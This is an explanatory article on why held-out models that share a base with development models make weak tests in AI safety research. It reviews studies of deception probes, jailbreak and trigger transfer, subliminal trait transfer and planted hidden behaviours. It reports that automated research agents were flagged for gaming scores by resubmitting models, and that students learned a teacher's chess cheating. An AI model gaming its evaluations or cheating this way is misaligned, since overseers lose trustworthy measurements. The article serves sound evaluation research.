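# Held-out models that share a base model with development models

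## Development models, held-out models and shared bases

In AI safety research, development models are the models researchers use to build, tune or select a method, benchmark or detector. Researchers keep held-out models out of that work and use them only to test whether the result generalises. For example, researchers who develop a training recipe that makes a language model less sycophantic, or a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception, want it to work on models they have not tried. Transfer is the degree to which a result obtained on one model holds on another.

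A held-out test is informative only to the extent that the held-out models differ from the development models. Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so many people make their own by modifying one that somebody else has published. A researcher who picks ten models from a public repository can easily end up with variations on two or three originals. If one of those originals was also used in development, the held-out models derived from it are less new than they appear.

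### Why researchers keep models back

If a developer tries a hundred versions of a detector on one model and keeps the best, some of the winning score is luck and some comes from quirks of that model. The development score alone cannot separate these from real improvement. The same problem arises in contests between human teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US intelligence research programme that graded competing detectors of hidden backdoors on sequestered data, and it includes a section on detector overfitting.

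AI agents that optimise a safety score make overfitting to the development models worse because they try so many things. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looking for ways to train a strong model with only a weak model as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method recovered. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Both development models were small Qwen models from Alibaba. One of the agents' best methods produced no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

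Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same work, that the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that this was partly due to how they read off the strong model's preferences, and a test of one method on one model is weak evidence in any case. But they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular models and datasets they were found on, which is the problem held-out models are meant to detect.

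Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) included more of these checks in a later experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set agents to work on ten failures, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents repeatedly retrained a small open model and saw its scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The winner was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 methods, which biases its score upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their monitors also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved little more than resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

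The researchers tested the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw, in multi-turn behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also used the hidden benchmark to choose which method went on to the audits, so they treat it as a validation set and only the audit as the test. The same rule should apply to models. If someone uses a model's score to choose between methods, that model is a development model, even if the paper calls it held-out.

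### How one model comes from another

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Training from scratch starts with random weights, called the initialisation. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which produces a pretrained model. If somebody makes another model starting from the pretrained model's weights, the pretrained model is a base model and the new one is a derivative. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, and a model's lineage is the chain of weights it descends from. A family is a group of models that one developer sells or names together, whether or not they share weights.

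The common routes from one model to another differ in what they pass on.

| Route | What the developer does | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Trains a base model on requests and good answers, giving a "chat" or "instruct" version | Inherited, with small changes | Knowledge mostly inherited; manner of answering changes |
| Further fine-tuning | Trains on a narrower task, subject or persona | Inherited, with small changes | Mostly inherited, except where the new data aim to change it |
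| Continued pretraining | Trains on a large further body of text | Inherited as a starting point; larger changes | Inherited in part; can drift far |
| Pruning | Removes layers or units, often followed by more training | Inherited in part | Inherited in part |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models | Inherited from every parent | A mixture |
| Distillation | Trains one model on another's outputs | None from the teacher | Inherited in part |

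After continued pretraining, a model can behave very differently from its base while its weights still show the connection. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 through CodeLlama, a programming model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llemma's weights still show its link to Llama 2 after training on 750 billion additional tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Zhu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that models assign to the next token, and found that CodeLlama differed more from Llama 2 than did two models that share no weights with Llama 2.

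Pruning changes a model's size, which can hide its relationship to the original. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B from 32 layers to 28 and reducing the inner width of each layer from 14,336 units to 8,192. Developers can also splice models, taking some layers from an existing model and building the rest anew. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, contains layers from Mistral-7B. Quantisation hardly counts as making a new model, since it stores the same weights at lower precision.

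Distillation differs from the other methods because the student model has its own lineage, separate from the teacher's. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used it to plant hidden behaviours in test models. A version of Claude Sonnet displayed the intended behaviour in 3,000 conversations, and the researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these together with 3,000 ordinary ones. The resulting model learned the behaviour from Claude but descends only from Llama, since its weights are Llama's with small additions. If the student had started from random weights, it would still have learned the behaviour while sharing no weights with any earlier model.

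### The arithmetic of a merge

A merge is a model made by combining the weights of several models, usually derivatives of one base. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the idea behind many current recipes: subtract the base's weights from a fine-tune's weights, and treat the difference as a thing that one can scale, add or subtract. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, write the merge of several derivatives as

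$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i\,(W_i - W_0)$$

where $W_0$ stands for the base's weights, $W_i$ for those of derivative number $i$, $\alpha_i$ for the share given to that derivative, and $\lambda$ for an overall scale. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the shares add up to 1, the merge is simply a weighted average of the derivatives, the form that *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on Thai and financial models, gives.

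In a toy model with two weights, the base might be (1.00, −2.00), with one fine-tune at (1.02, −2.01) and another at (0.99, −1.97). The fine-tunes differ from the base by (+0.02, −0.01) and (−0.01, +0.03). These differences average to (+0.005, +0.010), so the merge is (1.005, −1.990). Its straight-line distance from the base is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 and 0.032 for the two fine-tunes. They moved the weights in partly opposite directions, so averaging cancelled some of the movement. An unrelated model might be at (−0.70, 0.40), nearly 3 away from the base.

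This result holds for any numbers, because an average of derivatives can never lie further from the base than its furthest parent. Some methods add the differences from the base instead of averaging them. In the example, that gives (1.01, −1.98), which is still only 0.022 from the base.

Real merges mostly behave the same way. Hitit and colleagues merged between 2 and 12 public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models, and with most methods the resulting weights stayed very close to the base. Average accuracy also changed little, and the most successful method usually improved on the base by less than one percent. Two methods that rework the differences before adding them back, Iso-C and TSV-M, produced weights several times further from the base, and accuracy fell. The models they produce are still derivatives of the base, since the calculation starts from $W_0$.

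Two models can have similar weights and still behave differently in important ways. In *AuditBench*, the researchers gave Llama hidden habits by training small add-on sets of weights, leaving Llama's own weights unchanged.

The parent models of a merge nearly always share a base. The hidden units in a network have no natural order, and shuffling them while adjusting the connections to match leaves the network's computation unchanged. Two models trained from separate random starts therefore keep similar features in different places, and averaging their weights combines unrelated features. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe the usual outcome as a catastrophic loss of performance. Fine-tunes of one base keep the base's order, so their weights line up. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that existing merging methods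 overwhelmingly assume the same initialisation and architecture. Without evidence to the contrary, a merge on a public repository is therefore best treated as another derivative of a single base.

### Independent in weights

Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they started from separate random initialisations, and they based a statistical test of two models' weights on that definition. The definition ignores everything after initialisation, including the training data, so two models with separate random starts count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other's outputs. To check their test, they trained two independent models of the same design, OLMo 7B, on the same dataset, changing only the initialisation and the order of the data.

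This definition of "independent" is narrower than the everyday meaning, so "independent in weights" is the safer phrase. The definition suits questions about copying but is less informative about behaviour, because models trained on the same text may well make the same mistakes. It also does not distinguish parents from siblings, because a base and its fine-tune are not independent, and neither are two fine-tunes of that base.

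A model's name is a poor guide to which base it descends from. The first Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B belong to the same family, but their weights are independent. Version 1.5 of the chat model Vicuna descends from Llama 2, but version 1.1 does not. Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, turned out to descend from Meta's Llama 2 70B. When names and records don't establish a model's descent, investigators use fingerprints, which are measurements of weights, activations or outputs that stay similar among derivatives and differ between unrelated models. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which a model already has, from watermarks, which a developer must add deliberately.

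### Two claims a held-out test can support

"It generalises to held-out models" can mean that a method works on new derivatives of known bases or, more strongly, that it works on models others built from scratch. The weaker claim is enough for a company that hosts thousands of customers' fine-tunes of one Llama model. A government institute that expects to examine next year's models from several developers needs the stronger one.

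For the first claim, a related held-out model is fair evidence, because it is the kind of model the claim is about. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) say they want to audit many models derived from one shared starting model. Their adapter is a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned in fine-tuning. They trained it on fine-tunes of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on others, including the 56 models of *AuditBench*, which came from different training methods. An auditing agent using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. All 56 models share the adapter's starting model, which is acceptable for this claim. The researchers trained separate adapters for Qwen models.

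The second claim needs a different sort of test, and *Rift* (2026) has the right design for it. The study trains a deception probe on Qwen and applies it to Phi-3 and SmolLM2, which come from other developers. The probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations. Activations from different families are not directly comparable, so the method first converts them into a form that is. The probe detected deception in both models. However, the prompts that called for lies were longer than the honest ones, and when the researchers padded the honest prompts to match, the results across families were mixed, so some of the apparent transfer may have come from prompt length.

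An invented example shows the problem with confusing the two claims. A team tunes a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it catches 90% of deceptive answers. They then test it on three public fine-tunes of that model, for medicine, law and role-play, where it catches 88%, 91% and 86% respectively. They report that the probe "generalises to three unseen models".

These results are decent evidence for the first claim, though only for a single base, and weak evidence for the second. All three fine-tunes inherited the order of hidden units from the development model, so the features that the probe relies on are probably still in the same place. A model with its own initialisation would have them somewhere else, and the test provides no evidence of how the probe would perform on it. The three results also aren't independent, because the models are related. The effective number of models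 is the number of unrelated models that would give as much information as the related ones tested, and here it is likely to be below three, perhaps not far above one. A failure would have been more informative, because a probe that fails on a medical fine-tune of its own development model is unlikely to work on an unrelated model.

A fourth fine-tune would add little support for the stronger claim. Llama-3.2-3B was pruned from Llama-3.1-8B, so it is less independent than its new version number and smaller size suggest. Llama 2 would be a better addition, since Zhu and colleagues found no sign of shared weights between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. However, it comes from the same developer, and its training data may well overlap with Llama 3.1's. A model such as OLMo would meet both parts of "built from scratch by others", because another organisation trained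 it from its own random initialisation.

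## How much a shared base changes a safety result

A held-out model that shares a base with a development model weakens a test only if models with the same base tend to give the same result. Whether they do depends largely on what the result relies on. In one experiment, a student model reproduced its teacher's quirk in most of its answers when the two shared a base, and in only a few percent when they did not. In other cases, two models with the same base react to an attack in opposite ways while unrelated models react alike.

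### Why relatives might behave alike

Fine-tuning usually changes a base model's weights only slightly, so a pattern of activity that represents refusal in the base model probably represents it in its derivatives too.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) has some direct evidence. A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way, such as towards liking cats. The researchers extracted vectors for ten traits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, then checked whether adding a vector improved the prediction of a piece of text. It did so more reliably when the text and the vector came from the same model than when one came from Qwen and the other from OLMo. Between OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, two post-trained versions of OLMo 3 7B, adding a vector helped in every setting.

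Safety behaviour may be an exception. Developers usually fine-tune a finished base model to refuse harmful requests, so two derivatives of one base can receive very different safety training. When they do, a safety test mostly measures the effects of training they don't share.

### Weaknesses that similar models share

Some early numbers come from text classifiers, small models that sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 45,688 of them from Hugging Face and found that about 65% had an identifiable upstream model. They then took ten pairs, each a model and a fine-tune of it, and tried to fool both with altered inputs, using six methods and four datasets. On average, 78.57% of the samples that fooled the upstream model also fooled the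 fine-tune, although the paper's introduction gives 71.3%.

The overlap between related models is limited evidence of inheritance, because the test includes no unrelated pairs for comparison. Attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time on average across the 20 models, so a good deal of overlap would occur by chance. Some samples would probably fool any model easily, which would increase the overlap further. Fine-tuning made the eight models with the BERT design easier to fool, by about 17 percentage points on average, and made the two with the Electra design harder to fool. Related models can therefore share many specific failures even when their overall failure rates differ. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that large language models also inherit weaknesses from the pretrained models they start from.

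Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied similarity between models directly, whatever its cause. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. These were seven Llama models (versions 3 to 3.3), seven Gemma models and six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten responses, and its success is the highest of the ten.

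They measured similarity on harmless prompts, so that refusals could not affect it. For each of 10,000 ordinary instructions, they recorded a model's activations four-fifths of the way through its layers, and listed the 100 other instructions with the closest activations. The similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is the overlap between their lists:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Here $G_A$ is the set of links from each instruction to its neighbours in model $A$. If two models share an average of 50 of the 100 neighbours per instruction, the union contains 150 links per instruction, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours.

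For each pair of models, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other, counting a score of at least 0.5 as success. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also transferred well, so low similarity did not reliably predict weak transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so a few closely related models may account for part of the trend.

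Shared weights probably explain some of the similar pairs in the full set as well. The set includes both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta pruned from the 8B model. But Angell and colleagues did not sort their pairs by lineage, so the correlation can't be used to separate the effect of a shared base from that of shared training data or a common approach to safety training.

Their intervention is more informative. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model (the student) on the other's (the teacher's) answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. Similarity rose most with Gemma-2 27B as teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as student, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that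 were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

Two models can come to share weaknesses without sharing any weights. When the researchers distilled one Llama model into another, similarity barely changed, perhaps because it was already near its limit. The evidence that transfer increased is stronger than the evidence that greater similarity caused the increase. Distillation changes many things about a student model besides its similarity score, and the rise in transfer did not closely follow the rise in similarity during training. The experiment also covered only three pairs of models, with one training run each.

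### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The strongest evidence for an effect of shared weights comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from training data unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026, as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write number sequences. A student trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different bases, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student.

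Cloud and colleagues also have a theoretical account of why the base matters, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the student still has the base's weights, and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount $\delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some text respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

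$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The second expression measures how far the step points towards the teacher's weights. It is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any text moves the student either towards those weights or at right angles to that direction. The argument requires $\delta$ to be small. If the student has a different base, its weights are far from the teacher's, and nothing guarantees that imitating the teacher on number sequences will also transfer the rest of its behaviour.

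In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. They trained a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher to count letters and collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. After training on those answers, a student with the same base improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter counting. In a second setup, which restricted training to the models' attention layers, the student reached 59.8%. A control student, trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model, scored 26.6%.

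A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's data scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. But the test's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so guessing scores about 9%, and Nemotron started barely above that. Qwen already had some ability for the training to strengthen. The result fits the theory, but the two students differed in starting ability as well as in base model.

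Dubiński and colleagues also transferred behaviours more relevant to safety, always between models with the same base. In one case, students trained only on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Later work found that some of the effect survives when the teacher and student have different bases. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B student and a Llama-3.1-8B student on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen2.5-7B teacher told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had a single training run, though a smaller experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap.

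Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated two things that models with the same base share, their random initialisation and their pretraining data. They used two small research models, Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, which come in versions that differ in each. The Pythia versions were trained on the same data in different orders, and the OLMo versions were trained on different text. Tang and colleagues counted the runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured the gain in those runs.

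| What teacher and student share | Pythia: runs above all controls | Pythia: median gain in those runs | OLMo: runs above all controls | OLMo: median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full pretrained weights | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Only the random initialisation | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Only the data order (Pythia) or text (OLMo) | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
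| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

In every row, more students beat the controls than chance would explain, so the effect doesn't require a shared base, but a shared base makes it much larger. Sharing only the random initialisation is a poor substitute, since it helped somewhat in Pythia but did no better than sharing nothing in OLMo. The most important factor is that both models start fine-tuning from the same finished base, as two derivatives in a test set do.

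Tang and colleagues found that some public Pythia models released as having different random initialisations actually had the same one, so they had to train new models to make the comparison.

The advantage of a shared base also depends on the form of the training signal. In a second set of experiments, the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, which carry far more information than a list of numbers, and pairs with the same base had no consistent advantage. A preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30, the teacher with a different base passed on more of the preference than the teacher with the same base. Ordinary prose also seems to carry traits between model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer across models is possible when the training prompts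 cover a broad range of meanings.

Whether the tested models share a base could therefore skew a safety result in either direction. Suppose a team wants to know whether filtering a misaligned teacher model's outputs makes them safe for training student models. If every student shares the teacher's base, the team will overstate the risk to other models. If it tests only an unrelated student on number sequences, it may approve a filter that fails badly for models that share the teacher's base.

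### A benchmark that hardly changed when a family was removed

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, found little sign that family membership matters. They generated a large pool of jailbreak prompts from 200 harmful requests and kept the 500 that worked on the most development models. The development models were Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma2-9B-IT and OLMo2-7B-Instruct. On ten held-out models, these 500 prompts drew out a harmful answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the best existing benchmark in the comparison.

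The test also covered 13 held-out models in five groups. Ten of the 13 gave harmful answers more often than the average development model, and all of them did so more than 60% of the time. The models are grouped by size, age, family and purpose, so the groups don't show which models share weights with a development model.

| Group | Held-out models | Known to share a base with a development model |
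|---|---|---|
| Larger versions | Gemma2-27B-IT, Llama3.1-70B-Instruct | Neither |
| Newer generation | Gemma3-12B-IT, Gemma3-4B-IT | Neither |
| Unseen families | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-4, GPT-4o | None |
| Reasoning models | QwQ-32B, o1, R1-Distill-Llama3-8B | R1-Distill, which DeepSeek built on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Specialised models | Med-RLVR-MedQA-3B, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, TxGemma-9B-Chat | CodeLlama (Llama 2) and TxGemma (Gemma 2) |

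Only three of the 13 held-out models appear to share a base model with a development model. The high scores on GPT-4o, o1 and Phi-4 are better evidence of generalisation than the scores on those three, and they suggest that the benchmark works without shared weights.

To check for bias towards the development families, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without the two Llama models and then without the Gemma model. Removing Llama lowered the success rate on Llama3.1-70B-Instruct from 93.8% to 93.6%, and on Llama-3-8B-RR from 7.0% to 5.6%. Removing Gemma lowered the rate on Gemma2-27B-IT from 90.2% to 88.6%, and on Gemma3-12B-IT from 97.4% to 96.8%. They concluded there was no evidence of significant bias.

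These changes are too small to interpret individually. A rate of 90.2% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a fall of 1.6 points could easily be noise. All four rates did fall, by about one point on average, which hints at a small effect. But each removal also left fewer development models for selecting prompts, and Zhang and colleagues show elsewhere that this makes a weaker benchmark. They report no figures for unrelated held-out models in this test, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from having fewer development models.

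The rankings of the held-out models were also stable. Dropping the Llama family changed the order of three of the 45 possible pairs of models, and dropping either Gemma or OLMo changed two. Building a new benchmark from the remaining prompts, with the same development models, changed four. Leaving out a family therefore changed the ranking no more than choosing different prompts did.

The choice of models is the more serious limitation for the question of shared bases. The four models in the removal test share family names with the development models, but none clearly shares weights with them. Llama3.1-70B and Gemma2-27B are much larger than the development models in their families, and Gemma 3 is a new generation. The closest is Llama-3-8B-RR, a hardened version of Llama 3 8B, which is the same size as the development model Llama 3.1 8B. We can't tell from the version numbers whether Llama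 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B share weights. Llama-3-8B-RR also resisted 93% of the prompts from the start, so the removal could not lower the success rate by much.

The test therefore gives some evidence that a benchmark of this kind isn't tuned to a developer's house style, but almost none about the effect of shared weights. Zhang and colleagues could have tested that effect with the models they already had, by removing Gemma2-9B-IT from development and comparing the change on TxGemma-9B-Chat with the change on a model not derived from Gemma.

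Another of their checks suggests that the effect would have been small. They took multi-turn prompts made with each of the four development models and ran them on all four. The prompts worked about as well on the other three models as on the model they were made with. If prompts have no advantage on the same model they were made with, they are unlikely to have one on a model that shares its base. The check covers only one attack method, but its result fits the benchmark's prompts, which are ordinary readable text. Whatever makes them persuasive to one model probably works on others with similar training.

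### When safety training matters more than the base

Other attacks use triggers, which are strings of mostly meaningless tokens found by running a search procedure on a particular model, so they may depend heavily on that model's weights. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested triggers on 13 open models. They found three triggers for each source model or group of models and measured how much each trigger raised the rate of harmful responses to 25 requests.

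Triggers found on Llama2-7B-Chat did not reliably work on Llama2-13B-Chat, or vice versa. This doesn't test the effect of a shared base, because the two models, though from the same family, differ in size and Meta trained them separately. It is also a weak test of transfer, because the triggers worked poorly even on the models they were found on. Those found on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's harmful response rate by only 4 points on average.

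Triggers that Meade and colleagues found on Vicuna-7B version 1.5 had an average effect close to zero on Llama2-7B-Chat, even though both models are built on Llama 2. The same triggers did transfer to Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, which descend from the first Llama and so have weights independent of Vicuna 1.5's.

Safety training is a likely explanation. Llama2-7B-Chat was one of six models in the study trained with preference optimisation, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. The average effect of triggers from Vicuna and Guanaco was close to zero on all six. Guanaco and Koala had only been fine-tuned on example answers.

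Meade and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base themselves. One of their models learned from Llama2-7B-Chat's own answers and refused plain harmful requests almost as often as the safety-trained models did. It shares a base with Llama2-7B-Chat and answers ordinary requests similarly, but the two differed sharply under attack. When the researchers searched for triggers directly on each model, 100 steps were enough to raise the fine-tuned model's harmful response rate by at least 40 points, while Llama2-7B-Chat showed no increase. They found one exception to the pattern, a small model that was easy to attack despite preference optimisation, so the training method may not be the whole explanation.

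Vision-language models are a further reason for caution. Each joins an image-processing network to a language model, so two models can share one component and differ in the other. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* covers more than 40 of these models, including 18 that the researchers trained and released. They optimised images to make one model, or a group of models, comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models they were made for but hardly at all on others, whether or not the models shared a language model or an image network.

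The attack partly transferred in only two situations, between models with identical pretraining and initialisation but slightly different vision-language training data, and between checkpoints from a single model's training. A shared component is not enough for this kind of attack to transfer, and even near-copies share only part of the weakness. A held-out model with the same language model as the development model but a different image network would therefore be a reasonably demanding test, although the two would appear closely related on paper.

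### Which results depend most on shared weights

The experiments suggest a rough order, based on what each kind of result relies on.

| Kind of result | Dependence on shared weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A trait learned from narrow data with no related meaning, such as numbers | Very strong | Large effects with the same base, small ones without it, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, and in the work of Tang and colleagues |
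| A tool that reads or changes activations, such as a probe or steering vector | Probably strong | Steering vectors worked across two versions of OLMo 3, and less reliably between OLMo and Qwen |
| An image optimised on one model | Strong, but only near-copies are close enough | Partial transfer between near-identical vision-language models, and almost none otherwise |
| A meaningless string optimised on one model | Weaker than the effect of safety training | Vicuna's triggers failed on a relative and worked on unrelated models |
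| A trait learned from full token probabilities or broad prose | Weak | Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a shared base with full probabilities |
| A readable prompt selected on several models | Probably weak | The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues worked on unrelated models |

The order is tentative because the studies used different models and measures. The row on probes matters a great deal for safety work, but its support is among the weakest because the evidence concerns steering vectors. The *Rift* probe did work across model families, but only with converted activations.

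For results near the bottom of the table, removing held-out models that share a base with a development model may change little. Differences in safety training are a bigger concern there. Testing on ten unrelated models with only light safety training could make an attack look far more general than it is, and could make a defence look good or bad for reasons that have nothing to do with its design.

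## Tracing each model's declared base

Researchers can only allow for a shared base if they know about it, and the easiest way to find out is to read what developers have published. For each development and held-out model, they can read the model card (the description on its repository page) and any technical report, then check the repository's base-model field, licence, configuration file and tokenizer. They can then record the model's parent and repeat the process for each parent until they reach a model trained from random weights.

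### What each item can establish

The best documentary evidence of a model's base is a statement from the people who trained it, naming the weights they started from. "Fine-tuned from" and "initialised from" refer to weights, but "based on" may refer only to a design or a training recipe.

Researchers disagree about whether official statements or machine-readable records are better evidence of a model's base. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), a study of fingerprints, graded the public evidence for 22 parent–child pairs. It gave the top grade to 15 pairs with structured records, such as a base-model entry, and the second grade to six with an explicit official statement in prose. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that the base-model entry on Hugging Face is optional and unverified. They accepted a parent only if the publishing organisation's own documents supported it. Putting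 official statements first seems better for checking a held-out set, because they at least come from somebody who should know the training history.

The base-model field is still a good lead. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, it holds one model's identifier, or a list of them for a merge. The site infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter (a small set of added weights), a merge or a quantised copy unless the uploader specifies this, so the displayed relationship may be a guess. The entry may also come from someone other than the developer. In *Add base model metadata*, Hugging Face employee davanstrien proposed a missing entry for another user's model, and Bin Adil and Aamir mention a volunteer sprint to add more missing entries.

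A model's licence can reveal its base model because some licences also apply to derivatives. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of machine-learning licences, including Meta's Llama licence, that can require fine-tunes to keep the original restrictions on use. A Llama licence in a repository with no declared base therefore strongly suggests a Llama base, but it doesn't prove shared weights, since Meta's Llama 3.1 licence also sets terms for models trained on Llama's outputs.

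The absence of a parent's licence is much weaker evidence. Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of the 4,077 permissively labelled models they checked had no licence text. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, followed licences along chains of models and found that about a third of the patterns were incompatible. In the most common incompatible pattern, a model with a non-commercial licence had a descendant whose licence allowed commercial use.

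The configuration file, `config.json`, contains the settings a program needs to rebuild the network, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and sometimes the parent's name. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file for a model called rockchatbot, in which `_name_or_path` is `microsoft/DialoGPT-small` and `model_type` is `gpt2`. The first entry may identify the parent, but it can also be a folder path on the developer's own machine, or be left over from a file the developer copied before training new weights. The second entry gives only the architecture. Finding out whether DialoGPT-small descends from GPT-2's weights requires checking DialoGPT's own documentation.

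The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, provides similar evidence. If two models have the same unusual vocabulary, that justifies a closer look, but developers can reuse an existing tokenizer for an entirely new model or add tokens to a derivative's tokenizer.

Most of these records name only the immediate parent. Llemma's is CodeLlama and Vicuna v1.5's is Llama 2, so comparing immediate parents would miss that both models descend from Llama 2. Tracing a merge requires a separate chain for each parent. Monarch-7B combines three fine-tunes in published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and all three descend from Mistral 7B.

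A chain properly ends only where a developer states that training began from random weights. An empty base-model field is not enough, because the uploader may have left it blank.

### How many models declare a base

Most models on Hugging Face have no base-model tag. Jewitt and colleagues collected the records of all 1,922,385 models on the site on 8 August 2025, and 568,496 of them (29.6%) had the tag. Earlier that year, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) had reported in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models specified a parent.

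The share of derivatives without a base tag is below 70%, because both totals include models that have no base to declare. Neither study counts those models. If 80% of the models on the site were derivatives, 63% of derivatives would lack a tag, and if only half were, 41% would. The site has since grown to nearly three million models, so the proportion may have changed.

Model cards fill some of the gaps, but there are conflicting estimates of how many models have one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67.04% of models have a card, whereas Horwitz and colleagues write in one place that over 60% lack one and in another that over 50% do. The 67.04% figure is easier to trust because it comes with a count of the cards analysed, 1,247,149. Half of those cards contain 238 words or fewer, which leaves little room for a training history.

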